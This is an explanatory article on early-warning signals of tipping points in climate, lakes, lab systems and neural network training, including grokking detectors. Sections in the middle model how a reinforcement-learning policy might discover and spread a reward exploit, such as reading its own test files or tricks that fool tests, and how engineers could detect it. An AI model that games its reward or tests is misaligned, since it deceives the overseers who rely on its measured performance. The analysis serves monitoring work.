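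Variance and autocorrelation tend to rise before any large excursion, whether or not a transition follows. J. M. Drake had proposed that they tend to rise just before a chance escape, and that this could serve as a forecast. Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, tested the idea on a system with only one stable state, so it could not tip. From a large set of simulated runs, they kept those in which the system strayed at least 3.6 standard deviations to one side, and they computed the signals over the stretch leading up to that point. Kendall's tau tended to be positive there too.

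The excursions are also quick. Boettiger and Hastings point out that the wait for a large deviation grows exponentially with the square of its size, while the duration of the deviation grows only with the logarithm of its size. In the example above, the likeliest climb from 0.4 to −0.4 lasts about 4.4 time units, which is eight or nine measurements after an average wait of 285. If variance rises during the climb, the escape has already begun.

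The same two researchers had encountered this pattern earlier in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012). Anyone who tests the signals only on records that contain a jump has selected for large excursions, and will find rising trends even where chance alone caused the jump. The prosecutor's fallacy is to confuse the probability of the evidence given guilt or innocence with the probability of guilt given the evidence. Here, the mistake is to treat the share of jumps preceded by a rising trend as if it were the share of rising trends followed by a jump.

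Direct comparisons support the theory, but their results are less absolute. Sharma, Dutta and Gupta (2015), in *Anticipating regime shifts in gene expression*, simulated a gene whose protein switches on its own production, using an equation of the same form as the lake's. They found bifurcation-induced shifts easier to predict than noise-induced ones, and how well the signals worked depended strongly on the type of noise. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* reports that simulations with strong, constant noise gave no consistent signals, although weak or moderate ones sometimes appeared.

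That study also considers noise that gradually gets stronger. Raising $s$ from 0.2 to 0.3 in the example more than doubles the variance and shortens the mean wait about a hundredfold. In this case, rising variance would be a useful warning, even though the return rate has not changed.

Noise also shortens the warning before a real bifurcation. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen describe how observers have less time to detect the warning as the tipping point gets closer, because the wait for a chance escape shrinks. In the example, lowering $m$ from 0.25 to 0.16 cuts the mean wait from 285 to roughly 60, while the return rate falls only from 1 to 0.8 and the variance rises by 25%. With 100 measurements, which take 50 time units to collect, the standard error of the variance is about 21%. The observer would need most of the remaining time to detect a change hardly larger than the error.

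### Conditions that change too fast

Rate-induced tipping happens when a system lags too far behind a moving stable state. If the state moves at speed $v$ and the system closes the gap at a rate of $k$ times the gap, the gap settles at $v/k$. Ashwin and colleagues assume there is a largest gap from which the system can still recover, which they call the tipping radius, and the system tips if $v/k$ exceeds it. The return rate $k$ need not change before or during tipping. The same lag occurs in gradient descent. If the best value of a weight drifts by 0.001 per step and the return rate is 0.01, the weight trails by 0.1.

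In the running model, let the stable and unstable states slide upwards together at speed $v$, and let $y$ be the position of the system measured from the midpoint between them. Then

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = (m - v) - y^2$$

so sliding at speed $v$ has the same effect as lowering $m$ by $v$. With $m = 0.25$, the system loses track of its stable state once $v$ exceeds 0.25. If somebody stopped the slide at any moment and let the system settle, they would measure a return rate of 1. While the slide continues, however, the system lags behind in a flatter part of the valley, where disturbances decay at only $2\sqrt{m - v}$.

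Ashwin and colleagues expect the usual methods to work when a condition drifts steadily and the problem becomes a bifurcation in a frame of reference that moves with the drift. They do not expect them to work in general, because the drift may speed up and slow down again in about the time the system takes to recover.

Ritchie and Sieber (2018), in *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping*, studied that harder case. They used the same kind of equation, scaled so that the return rate at rest is 2, and moved the stable state along an S-shaped ramp that starts slowly, moves fastest at time 0 and then levels off. The ramp was slightly too slow to cause tipping by itself (its speed parameter was 1.25, and the critical value is 1.33), but adding weak noise tipped about 36% of the runs.

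The autocorrelation had only just begun to rise at time 0, when one might expect the danger to be greatest, and the variance rose noticeably only afterwards. The escapes also came late, most often at about time 1.5, so both signals rose before the typical escape. Ritchie and Sieber conclude that the signals can still give forewarning, at least in this example.

The warning would be hard to use. A lead of 1.5 time units is only about three times the system's recovery time, which leaves little room for a rolling window. Ritchie and Sieber computed the variance and autocorrelation from the probability distribution over all possible runs, but an observer has only one run. Their calculation also included runs that had already begun to tip, although excluding more of them did not change when the rise began. In a companion paper, *Probability of noise and rate-induced tipping* (2018), they ask whether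 a rise in both signals means that a system will tip, and develop an approximation for the probability of tipping.

Ritchie and Sieber showed that the signals can appear before rate-induced tipping, but newer evidence suggests that they are poor at distinguishing a tip from a near miss. In *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping*, Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues (2026) used a simplified model of the Atlantic's overturning circulation to compare simulated runs that tipped with runs that did not. They applied the same pattern of forcing to both groups and varied only its speed. Variance rose in both groups, so an alarm based on it would have gone off in both.

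Nathaniel and colleagues propose a different indicator. They fit a model that predicts the system's next state from its present state and the outside forcing, and they track the model's error. The error should grow when the system can no longer follow its moving stable state. In their tests it rose much more in the runs that tipped, although in the ocean model it rose abruptly and close to the threshold. They note that the error can also grow for other reasons, such as stronger random fluctuations. The method needs a record of the forcing, which climate scientists often have to reconstruct. In neural network training, the forcing comes from settings such as the learning rate, the data mixture and the penalty strengths, which are all in the configuration file.

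One abrupt change can also supply the fast forcing for another. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) finds that when one system drives another, a warning can be possible for the first but not for the second. A similar chain might occur in a training run if, for example, a model suddenly learned to read the files containing its tests, and an exploit that depends on those files became available within a few steps.

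### Discovering an exploit

Discovering an exploit by chance resembles noise-induced tipping in its timing but not its mechanism. The model below is an illustration, and its numbers do not come from a real run.

Suppose a policy has a one-in-a-million chance of producing an exploit in each response, and each training step samples 1,024 responses. The exploit then has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in a given step, and it first appears after 977 steps on average. Each step is an independent attempt, as in Berglund's argument, so the waiting time varies just as widely. The exploit appears within 103 steps in 10% of runs and takes more than 2,250 steps in another 10%.

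The exploit adds nothing to the measured reward or the gradient until the model first samples it. Other updates may change its probability, for instance by reinforcing similar responses. The training log up to that step would look the same if the exploit did not exist, so no statistic computed from the log could reveal it.

Unlike the ball in the valley, the policy is not in a stable state during this wait. Only the limited number of samples delays the exploit. With an unlimited batch, training would reinforce it from the first step and it would start to spread. Doubling the number of responses per step halves the average wait. Drawing ten million responses from a saved checkpoint would produce about ten examples of the exploit before training had reinforced any of them, but someone would have to recognise them.

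Once found, the exploit can spread quickly. Suppose that the first few rewards bring its probability $p$ to 0.1%, so that it appears about once per batch, and that from then on it grows at a relative rate of 0.1 per step, slowing as it takes over:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 0.1\,p\,(1-p)$$

Under this rule, the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, rise by 0.1 each step. They are −6.9 when the exploit appears in 0.1% of responses and zero when it appears in 50%, so the increase from 0.1% to 50% takes about 69 steps.

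Reward variance is a poor warning of this change. If the exploit earns one unit more than honest work, the mixture of exploiting and honest responses adds $p(1-p)$ to the variance of the reward:

| Steps after reaching 0.1% | Exploit rate | Added variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 23 | 1% | 0.010 |
| 47 | 10% | 0.09 |
| 69 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 91 | 90% | 0.09 |

The added variance peaks during the change, when half the responses already contain the exploit. If the reward has a variance of 0.1 from other sources, the exploit raises the total by a tenth when 1% of responses contain it. An attentive engineer might notice that increase about 46 steps before the halfway point. The increase would come from a second kind of response in the batch, not from slower recovery.

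The constant growth rate is a simplification. In the plainest form of policy-gradient training, the push towards an exploit is proportional to how often it appears, so it spreads more slowly at first. If the share of exploiting responses rises from 0.1% to 50% this way, about 99% of that time passes before it reaches 10%. The final rise then looks more sudden on a plot, but there is far more time to detect the exploit by counting exploiting responses.

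### A steep rise without a bifurcation

Discovery is not needed for a steep curve. Many reinforcement-learning runs include a KL penalty, which subtracts from the reward in proportion to how far the policy has moved from its starting point. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) Let $q$ be the starting probability of the exploit, $D$ its reward gain over honest work and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Considering only the choice between exploiting and not exploiting, training tries to maximise

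$$pD - \beta\left[p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\right]$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $p$ to zero gives

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{q}{1-q} + \frac{D}{\beta}$$

so the penalised optimum shifts the log-odds of exploitation by $D/\beta$. For $q$ equal to one in a million and $D = 1$:

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Optimal exploit rate |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.015% |
| 0.10 | 2.2% |
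| 0.08 | 21% |
| 0.07 | 62% |
| 0.06 | 95% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% |

Slowly relaxing the penalty $\beta$ from 0.10 to 0.05 takes exploitation at the optimum from rare to nearly universal. There is exactly one optimum for every $\beta$ above zero, and it moves smoothly as $\beta$ changes, even though a plot of exploitation could look like the lake's collapse. Strengthening the penalty again moves the optimum back along the same path, with no hysteresis. A real run would still have to sample the exploit before it could reach the optimum.

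The signals need not change either. If the log-odds move by 0.1 per step for each unit of net reward gain, they return to the optimum at a rate of $0.1\beta$ per step, whatever the value of $D$. With $\beta$ at 0.10, raising $D$ from 1 to 2 takes the optimal exploit rate from 2.2% to 99.8%, while the return rate stays at 0.01. Under the plain policy-gradient rule, the return rate is proportional to $\beta p(1-p)$, so recovery gets faster as the exploit rate approaches 50%.

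### When the advantage drifts slowly

Critical slowing down does occur on one route to exploitation. The policy must already sample the exploit, the exploit must at first receive less reward than honest solutions, and this gap must shrink slowly. A curriculum of increasingly hard programming problems could shrink the gap in this way, because honest solutions would pass less and less often while a trick that fools the tests half the time would keep working at the same rate.

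As another illustration, let $a$ be the exploit's advantage, expressed as its relative growth per step, which is negative at first. Let random variation in the updates convert a fraction $u = 0.0001$ of honest responses into exploiting ones at each step, and the same fraction back again. Then

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = a\,p\,(1-p) + u\,(1-2p)$$

The exploit rate settles where this expression is zero, and small disturbances around that point decay at the rate $\sqrt{a^2 + 4u^2}$:

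| Advantage $a$ | Settled exploit rate | Return rate | Autocorrelation over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| −0.01 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| −0.001 | 9% | 0.001 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.0002 | 0.998 |

Without the random conversion, the honest state would lose its stability exactly at $a = 0$, a true bifurcation. The conversion smooths the transition, so the return rate gets very low without reaching zero. In this example, the autocorrelation rises from 0.35 to 0.90 while 99% of responses are still honest, which is the kind of warning that the lake mathematics predicts.

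The drift has to be slow, however. If $a$ rises from −0.1 to zero over 1,000 steps, the policy can keep up for roughly the first 900. By then $a = -0.01$ and recovery takes about 100 steps, which is all the time left before the advantage reaches zero. Many reinforcement-learning runs last only a few hundred steps. If the same change took 200 steps, the policy would fall behind much earlier, at about $a = -0.02$.

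Measurement is a bigger obstacle. At an exploit rate of 0.1%, a batch of 1,024 responses contains about one exploiting response on average, but by chance one batch may contain none and the next two. This counting noise hides the slow fluctuations whose autocorrelation is rising, as the unrelated fluctuation did in the sensor example. Over the same period, the average count grows from about one to about ten per batch, which is much easier to see than the change in autocorrelation. The level therefore moves noticeably first, unlike in the lake, where the return rate fell before the level moved much.

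An engineer who suspects a particular exploit could avoid the counting noise by using the paired runs described earlier and raising the exploit's probability to a few per cent in one copy. The excess would halve about every seven steps at $a = -0.1$ and about every 69 steps at $a = -0.01$. The engineer can't do this for an exploit that nobody has thought of, and can only monitor the total reward, where the effect of a trick used in one response out of a hundred is easy to miss.

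## How the signals have performed on climate and ecological records

Records of the distant past let researchers test the signals on events whose outcomes are known. In *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change*, Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues (2008) examined eight abrupt climate shifts and found that the climate's fluctuations had slowed before all eight. Because every record ended in a shift, the study could not show how often fluctuations slow when no shift follows. It also offered no way to predict when a shift would come. In a news report on the study, *'Calm before storm' may foreshadow climatic tipping point* (2008), Scheffer said that the climate kept slowing until the moment of the shift, and that in practice it is difficult to say how close that moment is.

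The result also depends on how analysts process the data. In *Early warning of climate tipping points from critical slowing down*, Lenton, Livina and colleagues (2012) reanalyzed three climate records from the end of the last ice age, varying the detrending, window length and amount of smoothing. They found robust signs of slowing before the abrupt warming that ended the Younger Dryas, a cold spell about 12,000 years ago. The signs before the other two transitions were less clear.

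### Experiments in which the approach was known

In an experiment, researchers can push a system towards a bifurcation on purpose, so there is much less doubt about the mechanism. Boettiger and colleagues review four cases:

- Yeast cells that grow poorly when they are sparse, so that a thinned-out population can collapse. Variance and autocorrelation rose near the bifurcation.
- Cyanobacteria whose growth is inhibited by strong light. Autocorrelation rose and recovery slowed.
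- Water fleas on a shrinking food supply. Variability and autocorrelation rose before the population died out.
- A whole lake to which researchers added predatory fish, with a neighbouring lake as a control. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes report that variance and autocorrelation both rose as the lake's food web approached its shift.

The signals appeared in all four. Boettiger and colleagues add that detection is reliable at least when researchers have enough samples, repeated runs and controls, which field ecologists seldom have. The water fleas showed slowing without a sudden jump. The stable population shrinks smoothly to zero at their kind of bifurcation, so an observer could have seen the decline by counting the fleas.

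A fifth experiment confirms a prediction about flip bifurcations, the kind that occur in neural networks at the edge of stability. *Learning from the past* (Ma, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) used recordings of small clusters of chick heart cells whose beat changes from steady to alternating. Before the change, variance rose and lag-1 autocorrelation fell, as the mathematics of a flip bifurcation implies.

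Even with a known bifurcation, whether a warning appears can depend on how the system is measured. In the laser experiment described earlier, Marconi and colleagues disturbed the light with short pulses. Pulses of one microsecond produced no response far below the threshold, so they gave no warning there. Pulses of 2.5 microseconds did produce a response below the threshold, and it lasted longer as the laser approached the threshold. The responses varied so much from pulse to pulse that the team had to average many of them.

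Boettiger and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in a simulated population of juveniles, adults and predators. The signals appeared only in the juvenile numbers, when random disturbances affected the juveniles. When the same disturbances affected all three groups, no signal appeared, even though the bifurcation was the type the theory was developed for.

### The abrupt warmings of the last ice age

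During the last ice age, the North Atlantic region repeatedly warmed by 5 to 10 °C within a few decades and then cooled over hundreds or thousands of years. Climate scientists call these warmings Dansgaard–Oeschger events. The best record of them is an ice core from northern Greenland, in which the ratio of oxygen isotopes roughly tracks temperature.

Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfus Johnsen looked for signals in this core in 2010. *Climate bifurcation during the last deglaciation* (Lenton, 2012) reports that they found none before any of the events and concluded that noise had pushed the climate from one stable state to another. The 2008 study, using a different record, had found slowing before one of these events, the Bølling warming.

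A missing signal is weak evidence that a jump happened by chance, because real slowing can be too faint to detect in a single noisy record. Cimatoribus, Drijfhout and colleagues (2011), in *Dansgaard-Oeschger events*, therefore averaged the signals over events 2 to 16 and found a weak rise. Averaging 15 independent records reduces the random error by a factor of about 3.9, so a trend half the size of the error in each record becomes almost twice the size of the error in the average.

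To interpret the ice-core result, Cimatoribus and colleagues simulated several explanations. As expected, a drift towards a bifurcation produced signals and noise alone produced none. In an intermediate case, conditions swung back and forth without reaching the bifurcation. Noise caused every jump, but jumps were more likely when the bifurcation was near. Signals appeared before some of these jumps and not others, much as in the ice core. Cimatoribus and colleagues caution that other models could produce the same statistics.

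Niklas Boers later reported significant signals in a version of the Greenland record with finer time resolution. So the same ice core has yielded no signal, a weak average signal and a significant signal, depending on the resolution and the method. This is a problem for anyone hoping to use the signals in real time. An average over 15 past events may help explain why they happened, but it could not have been used to predict the next one.

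### The prosecutor's fallacy in numbers

All 15 records were chosen because the climate jumped, which is another reason to be careful with these averages. Boettiger and Hastings's warning about the prosecutor's fallacy applies to any collection chosen this way, and a made-up example shows how large the effect can be.

Suppose 1,000 lakes are equally stable and none is approaching a bifurcation, but 50 of them tip because of a chance run of bad weather. An analyst classifies variance as rising if its trend exceeds a threshold that only 20% of the untipped lakes exceed. Of the 50 lakes that tipped, 40% exceed it, because their last measurements before tipping include the start of the shift.

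| | Rising trend | No rising trend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tipped by chance | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Did not tip | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| All lakes | 210 | 790 | 1,000 |

No lake had become less stable, but an analyst who studies only the 50 lakes that tipped would find rising trends twice as often as expected and could mistake them for evidence of critical slowing down. The trends are also nearly useless as a warning, since only 9.5% of the lakes with a rising trend tipped (20 of 210), compared with 5% of all lakes.

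The remedy for selection bias is to include records that did not tip, and to compare those that did with simulations of chance jumps instead of with ordinary records. Cimatoribus and colleagues simulated chance jumps and saw no trend before them. Their ice-core signal was weak, however, and selection could account for part of it.

Even without this effect, signals can rise by chance in many of the records in a small collection. Ma and colleagues examined 12 records that each ended in a real transition: losses of oxygen in the Mediterranean Sea, the ends of two ice ages, and collapses in building activity among the Pueblo societies of the American Southwest. Variance rose before the transition in nine of the records, and autocorrelation rose in seven. If each trend were equally likely to go up or down, nine or more rises would occur about 7% of the time and seven or more about 39% of the time.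 The evidence is even weaker because two of the Mediterranean events appear in two sediment cores each, so the 12 records cover only ten events.

### Lakes that tipped and lakes that did not

O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, designed a test that avoids much of this problem. They collected long-term plankton counts from nine lakes, including Lake Washington in the United States, Lake Kinneret in Israel and Windermere in England. Before testing any signals, they identified which abrupt changes looked like bifurcations. They required the plankton counts to change abruptly over time, respond abruptly to gradual changes in temperature and nutrients, cluster around two levels, and show some sign of hysteresis.

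The study examined total plant plankton and total animal plankton in each of nine lakes, which makes 18 cases. Only four cases met the criteria for tipping, each in a different lake, so whether those lakes had tipped depended on which group of plankton was considered.

O'Brien and colleagues then tested the signals on 44 series that led up to one of these transitions and 242 that did not. They favoured the signals by choosing, for each method, the detrending and seasonal adjustment that worked best on the series that tipped. The most successful method combined several plankton series and recalculated the signal with each new measurement, using all the data up to that point. It classified 59% of monthly series and 71% of yearly series correctly, but the uncertainty ranges for both figures include 50%, the rate expected from guessing. The standard rolling-window method, applied to single yearly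 series, classified only 29% correctly.

These results do not rule out slowing. The series covered only nine to 30 years, and the researchers call their classification of the transitions a best guess. They also tested individual kinds of plankton without knowing which should show slowing, as most lake managers would have to. A manager with a good model of the lake could choose better, but O'Brien and colleagues ask whether the signals would then add any information to the model.

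Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes explain that most documented coral reef collapses followed heatwaves, storms or disease outbreaks, so little slowing should be expected beforehand, and the evidence for it is weak. On some Caribbean reefs, however, algae took over briefly and receded in the years before they took over permanently. Ecologists call this warning sign flickering, and a study of lake sediments also found it years before a lake turned murky. Flickering requires a second stable state that the system can already reach, and disturbances large enough to push it there.

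### Classifiers trained to recognise an approaching transition

Several groups have replaced the fixed signals with neural networks that learn what the approach to a transition looks like. Real transitions are too rare to train such a network, so researchers usually simulate thousands of them. They hope the simulated approaches resemble real ones, because systems near the same type of bifurcation behave alike.

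O'Brien and colleagues included one of these classifiers, EWSNet, in their lake test. It was right about 41% of the time, and its errors depended heavily on how the training data had been scaled. On monthly data, the unscaled version correctly classified 92% of the series that were about to tip but only 20% of those that were not. The scaled version correctly classified 12% and 77%, respectively. If 44 series were about to tip and 242 were not, the unscaled version would raise about 234 alarms, of which about 40 (17%) would be correct. Picking series at random would be correct 15% of the time. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a classifier might still be useful if missing a transition is much worse than intervening needlessly.

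Dylewsky, Lenton and colleagues trained classifiers on the Ising model, a simulated grid of tiny magnets that can suddenly align, in *Universal Early Warning Signals of Phase Transitions in Climate Systems* (2022). On new simulations of the same model, the classifiers were right 96% of the time for abrupt transitions and more than 99% of the time for continuous ones. The researchers then applied them to other systems and measured performance by the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen record with a transition than to one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best scores were 0.94 on simulated vegetation turning to desert and 0.97 on simulated sea ice.

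Dylewsky and colleagues got much less consistent results on abrupt shifts in four large climate models, with scores ranging from 0.90 to below 0.5. They had chosen these shifts for their abruptness, without knowing the causes, and they think it plausible that many did not involve a bifurcation or any other critical point. If so, a classifier that had learned to recognise critical slowing down would have had none to detect in those shifts.

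Classifiers can also fail for reasons other than a change of mechanism. A later study, *Neural models for prediction of spatially patterned phase transitions* (Dylewsky, Kéfi and colleagues, 2025), used three simulated systems that all had genuine transitions. The classifiers were close to perfect on systems they had trained on, but some did no better than chance on unfamiliar ones. A classifier trained on a vegetation model worked well on a model from physics, but one trained on the physics model did worse on the vegetation model. The researchers suspect that the systems share the same warning signs but show them at different strengths, so a classifier trained on strong signs misses weak ones.

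Ma and colleagues instead trained a separate classifier for each system on its own past transitions. They split the time between one transition and the next into early and late halves, generated thousands of artificial records with similar statistics from each half, and trained the classifier to tell the two sets apart. The estimated probability of a coming transition rose before all 12 of the later transitions. In a comparison that included stretches far from any transition, the classifiers beat variance and autocorrelation on every natural dataset except one sediment core, where autocorrelation did best.

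Such a classifier can use any difference between early and late data, even one unrelated to stability, so it doesn't need a bifurcation. But it might detect only how long ago the last transition was, or a slow trend that happened to accompany it. It also requires past transitions of the same kind, so it cannot warn of the first one.

### Can the signals give a date?

The most public dispute about early-warning signals concerns the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm water north at the surface and cold water back south at depth. In 2023, Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen fitted a model of a fold bifurcation, the type at which the lake's clear state disappears, to about 150 years of sea-surface temperatures. They estimated that the circulation would collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95% range from 2025 to 2095. Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues replied in 2024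 that the uncertainties were too large for such a prediction. Direct measurements of the circulation go back only to 2004, so the estimate uses sea-surface temperatures as a proxy. It also depends on the assumed type of bifurcation.

The estimated time to a tipping point depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose the variance of a record has doubled in 100 years while conditions drifted at a constant rate. If the system is approaching a fold, it has covered three quarters of the distance and will reach the fold in another 33 years. If it is approaching a bifurcation at which variance grows in inverse proportion to the distance, it has covered only half and has 100 years left. The estimate is also sensitive to noise. If the random disturbances became 10% stronger over the century, the fold would be 58 years away instead of 33.

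The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (2008) said in its press release on the eight past shifts that human influence is changing the climate as a whole too fast to produce the long records the method needs. The institute thought the method might still work for certain parts of the climate system.

Masuda's variance-only method, which compares a steeply rising curve with a straight line, was designed partly to locate tipping points. In simulations of several ecological and physical systems, it detected between 93% and 100% of approaching bifurcations. Locating them was much harder. Masuda counted a forecast as close if it missed the tipping point by no more than a tenth of that point's distance from the starting condition, and between 21% and 91% of forecasts met this standard, depending on the system.

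Masuda's method raised no false alarms in 200 runs of two models without a bifurcation. In one of these models, the variance grew only because the noise did, and Kendall's tau averaged 0.87, higher than in any of the systems that were approaching a bifurcation. But the variance in that model grew linearly, which is the alternative the method tests against, so noise that strengthened at an accelerating rate would be a harder test.

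Masuda did not apply the method to real data because, he says, there is still limited experimental evidence that variance rises steeply near tipping points. As far as he knows, successful uses of variance have relied on measurements under a few conditions or on a sustained increase, not on a clear divergence.

### What to expect in a new field

Detection rates above 90% are realistic, at least in simulation, when a bifurcation is definitely approaching, the noise is steady and data are plentiful. The laboratory experiments support this, but there are too few of them to give a rate. When the mechanism is unknown, the lake study suggests expecting the signals to be right only about half the time.

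Published case studies are more favourable. *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024) reviews two decades of them and reports that most early warnings performed well in the majority of studies. Much of the gap probably comes from how researchers choose their records. O'Brien and colleagues included many series in which nothing tipped, while earlier work had concentrated almost entirely on systems that did. Forecasts issued before the outcome was known would settle the question, but Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes note that such tests remain rare for drylands, one of the best-studied settings.

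In an unfamiliar system, the success rate depends mainly on what fraction of the abrupt changes are bifurcations. Suppose a method detects 95% of approaching bifurcations and raises an alarm by chance before 5% of other abrupt changes. It would warn of about 73% of all abrupt changes if three quarters of them were bifurcations, but only about 28% if a quarter were. In the second case, improving the statistics would hardly help.

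Nobody knows that proportion for neural networks. But unlike ecologists, engineers can repeat a training run many times with different random batches and keep the runs in which no tipping point occurs, so they can measure the false-alarm rate directly.

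## Tests on sudden generalisation and new abilities in supervised training

Few studies of neural networks have measured false alarms in this way. Researchers have proposed many signals for abrupt changes in supervised training, in which a network learns from examples with known answers. Most of their studies show only that some quantity moves before the change.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, sets stricter rules. An event is the first step at which the network's performance passes a fixed level. The forecaster sees the training log up to the current step and may raise one alarm. The alarm scores its lead time if it comes before the event and zero if it comes after. Any alarm in a run where the ability never appears counts as false. The alarm threshold must come from one set of runs, with at most 5% false alarms on that set, and the score must come from a different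 set.

Lead time means little without the false-alarm rate, because an alarm that goes off at the first step of every run has the longest possible lead time and is useless. Delaying the alarm until the change is under way may eliminate false alarms, but it leaves no time to act.

*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) also reports both how early alarms come and how often they are false. It tests a detector on five runs that grokked and 12 that did not, and finds that lower thresholds give earlier alarms but more false ones. Twelve runs give only a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate, since a detector with a true rate of 22% would still have a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on any of them.

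### Signals from the loss and its gradients

Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to forecast grokking in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*. They trained small transformers (the type of network behind language models) on modular addition, using different learning rates and weight decays. They noticed that the training loss oscillated early in runs that later grokked. To measure the oscillation, they took the loss over the first 400 steps, filtered out the slow trend and calculated the variance of what was left. The settings with high variance broadly matched those in which the network generalised within 10,000 steps.

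In one run, the network generalised at about step 7,000, so a forecast at step 400 would have come about 6,600 steps ahead. However, the forecast covers only whether grokking will happen, not when. High learning rates also made the loss oscillate more without leading to grokking.

Variance is one of the two classic early-warning signals, but this result does not reflect critical slowing down. Notsawo and colleagues compared variance across training settings rather than looking for a rise within a run. They also used the whole training set at every step, so there was no batch noise to be amplified as the state became less stable. The oscillations must have come from the optimiser, as they do at the edge of stability.

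Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, proposes a signal called the commutator defect, which measures how much the order of two gradient steps matters. Take two random batches, A and B. From the same starting weights, make one copy of the network step on A and then on B, and make another copy step on B and then on A. If the copies end at the weights $\theta_{AB}$ and $\theta_{BA}$, the defect is

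$$D = \frac{\lVert\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA}\rVert}{\lVert\eta g_A\rVert\,\lVert\eta g_B\rVert}$$

where $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients on the two batches, $\eta$ is the size of the step and the double bars denote length. If the gradients were the same everywhere, the order would not matter and the defect would be zero. The alarm goes off when the defect reaches ten times its starting level and also exceeds 20.

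Xu tested the alarm on two tasks. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the Dyck task, it reads a string of brackets and reports how many are open at each point. The alarm came before grokking in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that grokked, and the defect never reached the alarm level in the twelfth. On Dyck, the alarm came before grokking in all 15 runs that grokked. The lead times ranged from 200 to 112,000 steps.

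The alarm's timing is a poor guide to when grokking will happen. It went off at step 200 in all three Dyck runs with a learning rate of 0.001, but the networks grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. For SCAN, Xu fits the lead time as a power of the grokking time, with an exponent of 1.18 and an $R^2$ of 0.990 ($R^2$ is the share of the variation that a fit accounts for). The two times are bound to be related, because the lead time is the grokking time minus the alarm time. An alarm that went off at step 1,000 in all 11 runs would give a similar fit, with an exponent of 1.21 and an $R^2$ of 0.985.

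The evidence on false alarms is also limited. Xu compared six of the runs that grokked with six runs without weight decay and reports no false positives. That count shows only that none of the six comparison runs grokked, not that the defect stayed below the alarm level in them. In Xu's earlier experiments on modular arithmetic, curvature grew 30- to 50-fold even in runs that never grokked, and a tenfold rise is enough to trigger the alarm.

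A network with one weight $w$ suggests why the defect might rise so reliably. Suppose the loss on each batch is a bowl, with its lowest point at $a$ for one batch and at $b$ for the other. The defect then works out as

$$D = \frac{|a-b|}{|w-a|\,|w-b|}$$

The curvature cancels out, and the defect grows only because the gradients shrink as the weight approaches the two minima. Memorising the training examples also shrinks the gradients. Curvature matters in a real network, but dividing by two shrinking gradients has a similar effect there. The alarm may therefore be detecting memorisation, which by definition comes before grokking.

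Xu also suppressed updates outside the directions in which the weights had mostly been moving, which delayed or prevented grokking on all three tasks. Adding noise sped up grokking by about 40% on Dyck but had no effect in modular arithmetic. On SCAN, the network with added noise grokked at about step 8,500, compared with 9,500 to 17,500 for the networks without it. But three SCAN runs in the main experiment, with the same learning rate and no added noise, grokked earlier, at steps 6,500 to 7,200. The interventions suggest that movement outside the main directions helps the network generalise, but they do not test the alarm.

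The defect also does not measure critical slowing down. Nobody timed how quickly the network recovered from a disturbance. Xu interprets the rising defect as growing curvature, but for the return rate to fall to zero, curvature would have to shrink in at least one direction.

### Entropy in the network's representation

The layer before a network's output turns each example into a list of numbers, called its representation. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, measured how evenly these representations spread out. They recorded them for 512 examples and calculated the share $p_k$ of the total variance along each of $d = 128$ independent directions. The spectral entropy is

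$$\tilde H = -\frac{\sum_k p_k \ln p_k}{\ln d}$$

The entropy equals 1 when the variance is the same in all 128 directions and 0 when all of it lies along one. An even spread over 16 directions gives 0.57. In ten runs on modular addition, the entropy began near 0.78, equivalent to an even spread over about 44 directions. It had fallen to an average of 0.609, or about 19 directions, by the step when the networks generalised.

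Truong and colleagues' critical threshold of 0.609 is the average entropy at the grokking step, where the ten values ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. They report that the entropy fell below this threshold before grokking in every run, but if the entropy was still falling when a run grokked at 0.654, that run had not yet reached 0.609.

A second test looks for a drop of more than 0.05 within 1,000 steps and does not depend on that threshold. It detected a drop before grokking in all ten runs, on average 1,020 steps ahead, or 7% of the average grokking time of 14,360 steps. On a different task, combining permutations of five objects, it detected a drop before grokking in only five of ten runs. Truong and colleagues think the other five grokked too soon for the 1,000-step window to work.

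They also fit the number of steps remaining until grokking:

$$\Delta T = C\,(\tilde H - 0.609)^{1.65}, \qquad C = 245{,}000$$

The fit has an $R^2$ of 0.543, so it accounts for about half of the variation. At an entropy of 0.709, it predicts grokking in about 5,500 steps, but the 95% interval is roughly 6,000 steps either way, so grokking could be imminent or more than 11,000 steps away. The paper's headline error of 4.1% applies to forecasts made one step before grokking, when predicting immediate grokking would be almost perfectly accurate. The paper measures its average lead of 12,370 steps from the point when the forecast first comes within 20% of the true value, which nobody can identify until the run is over.

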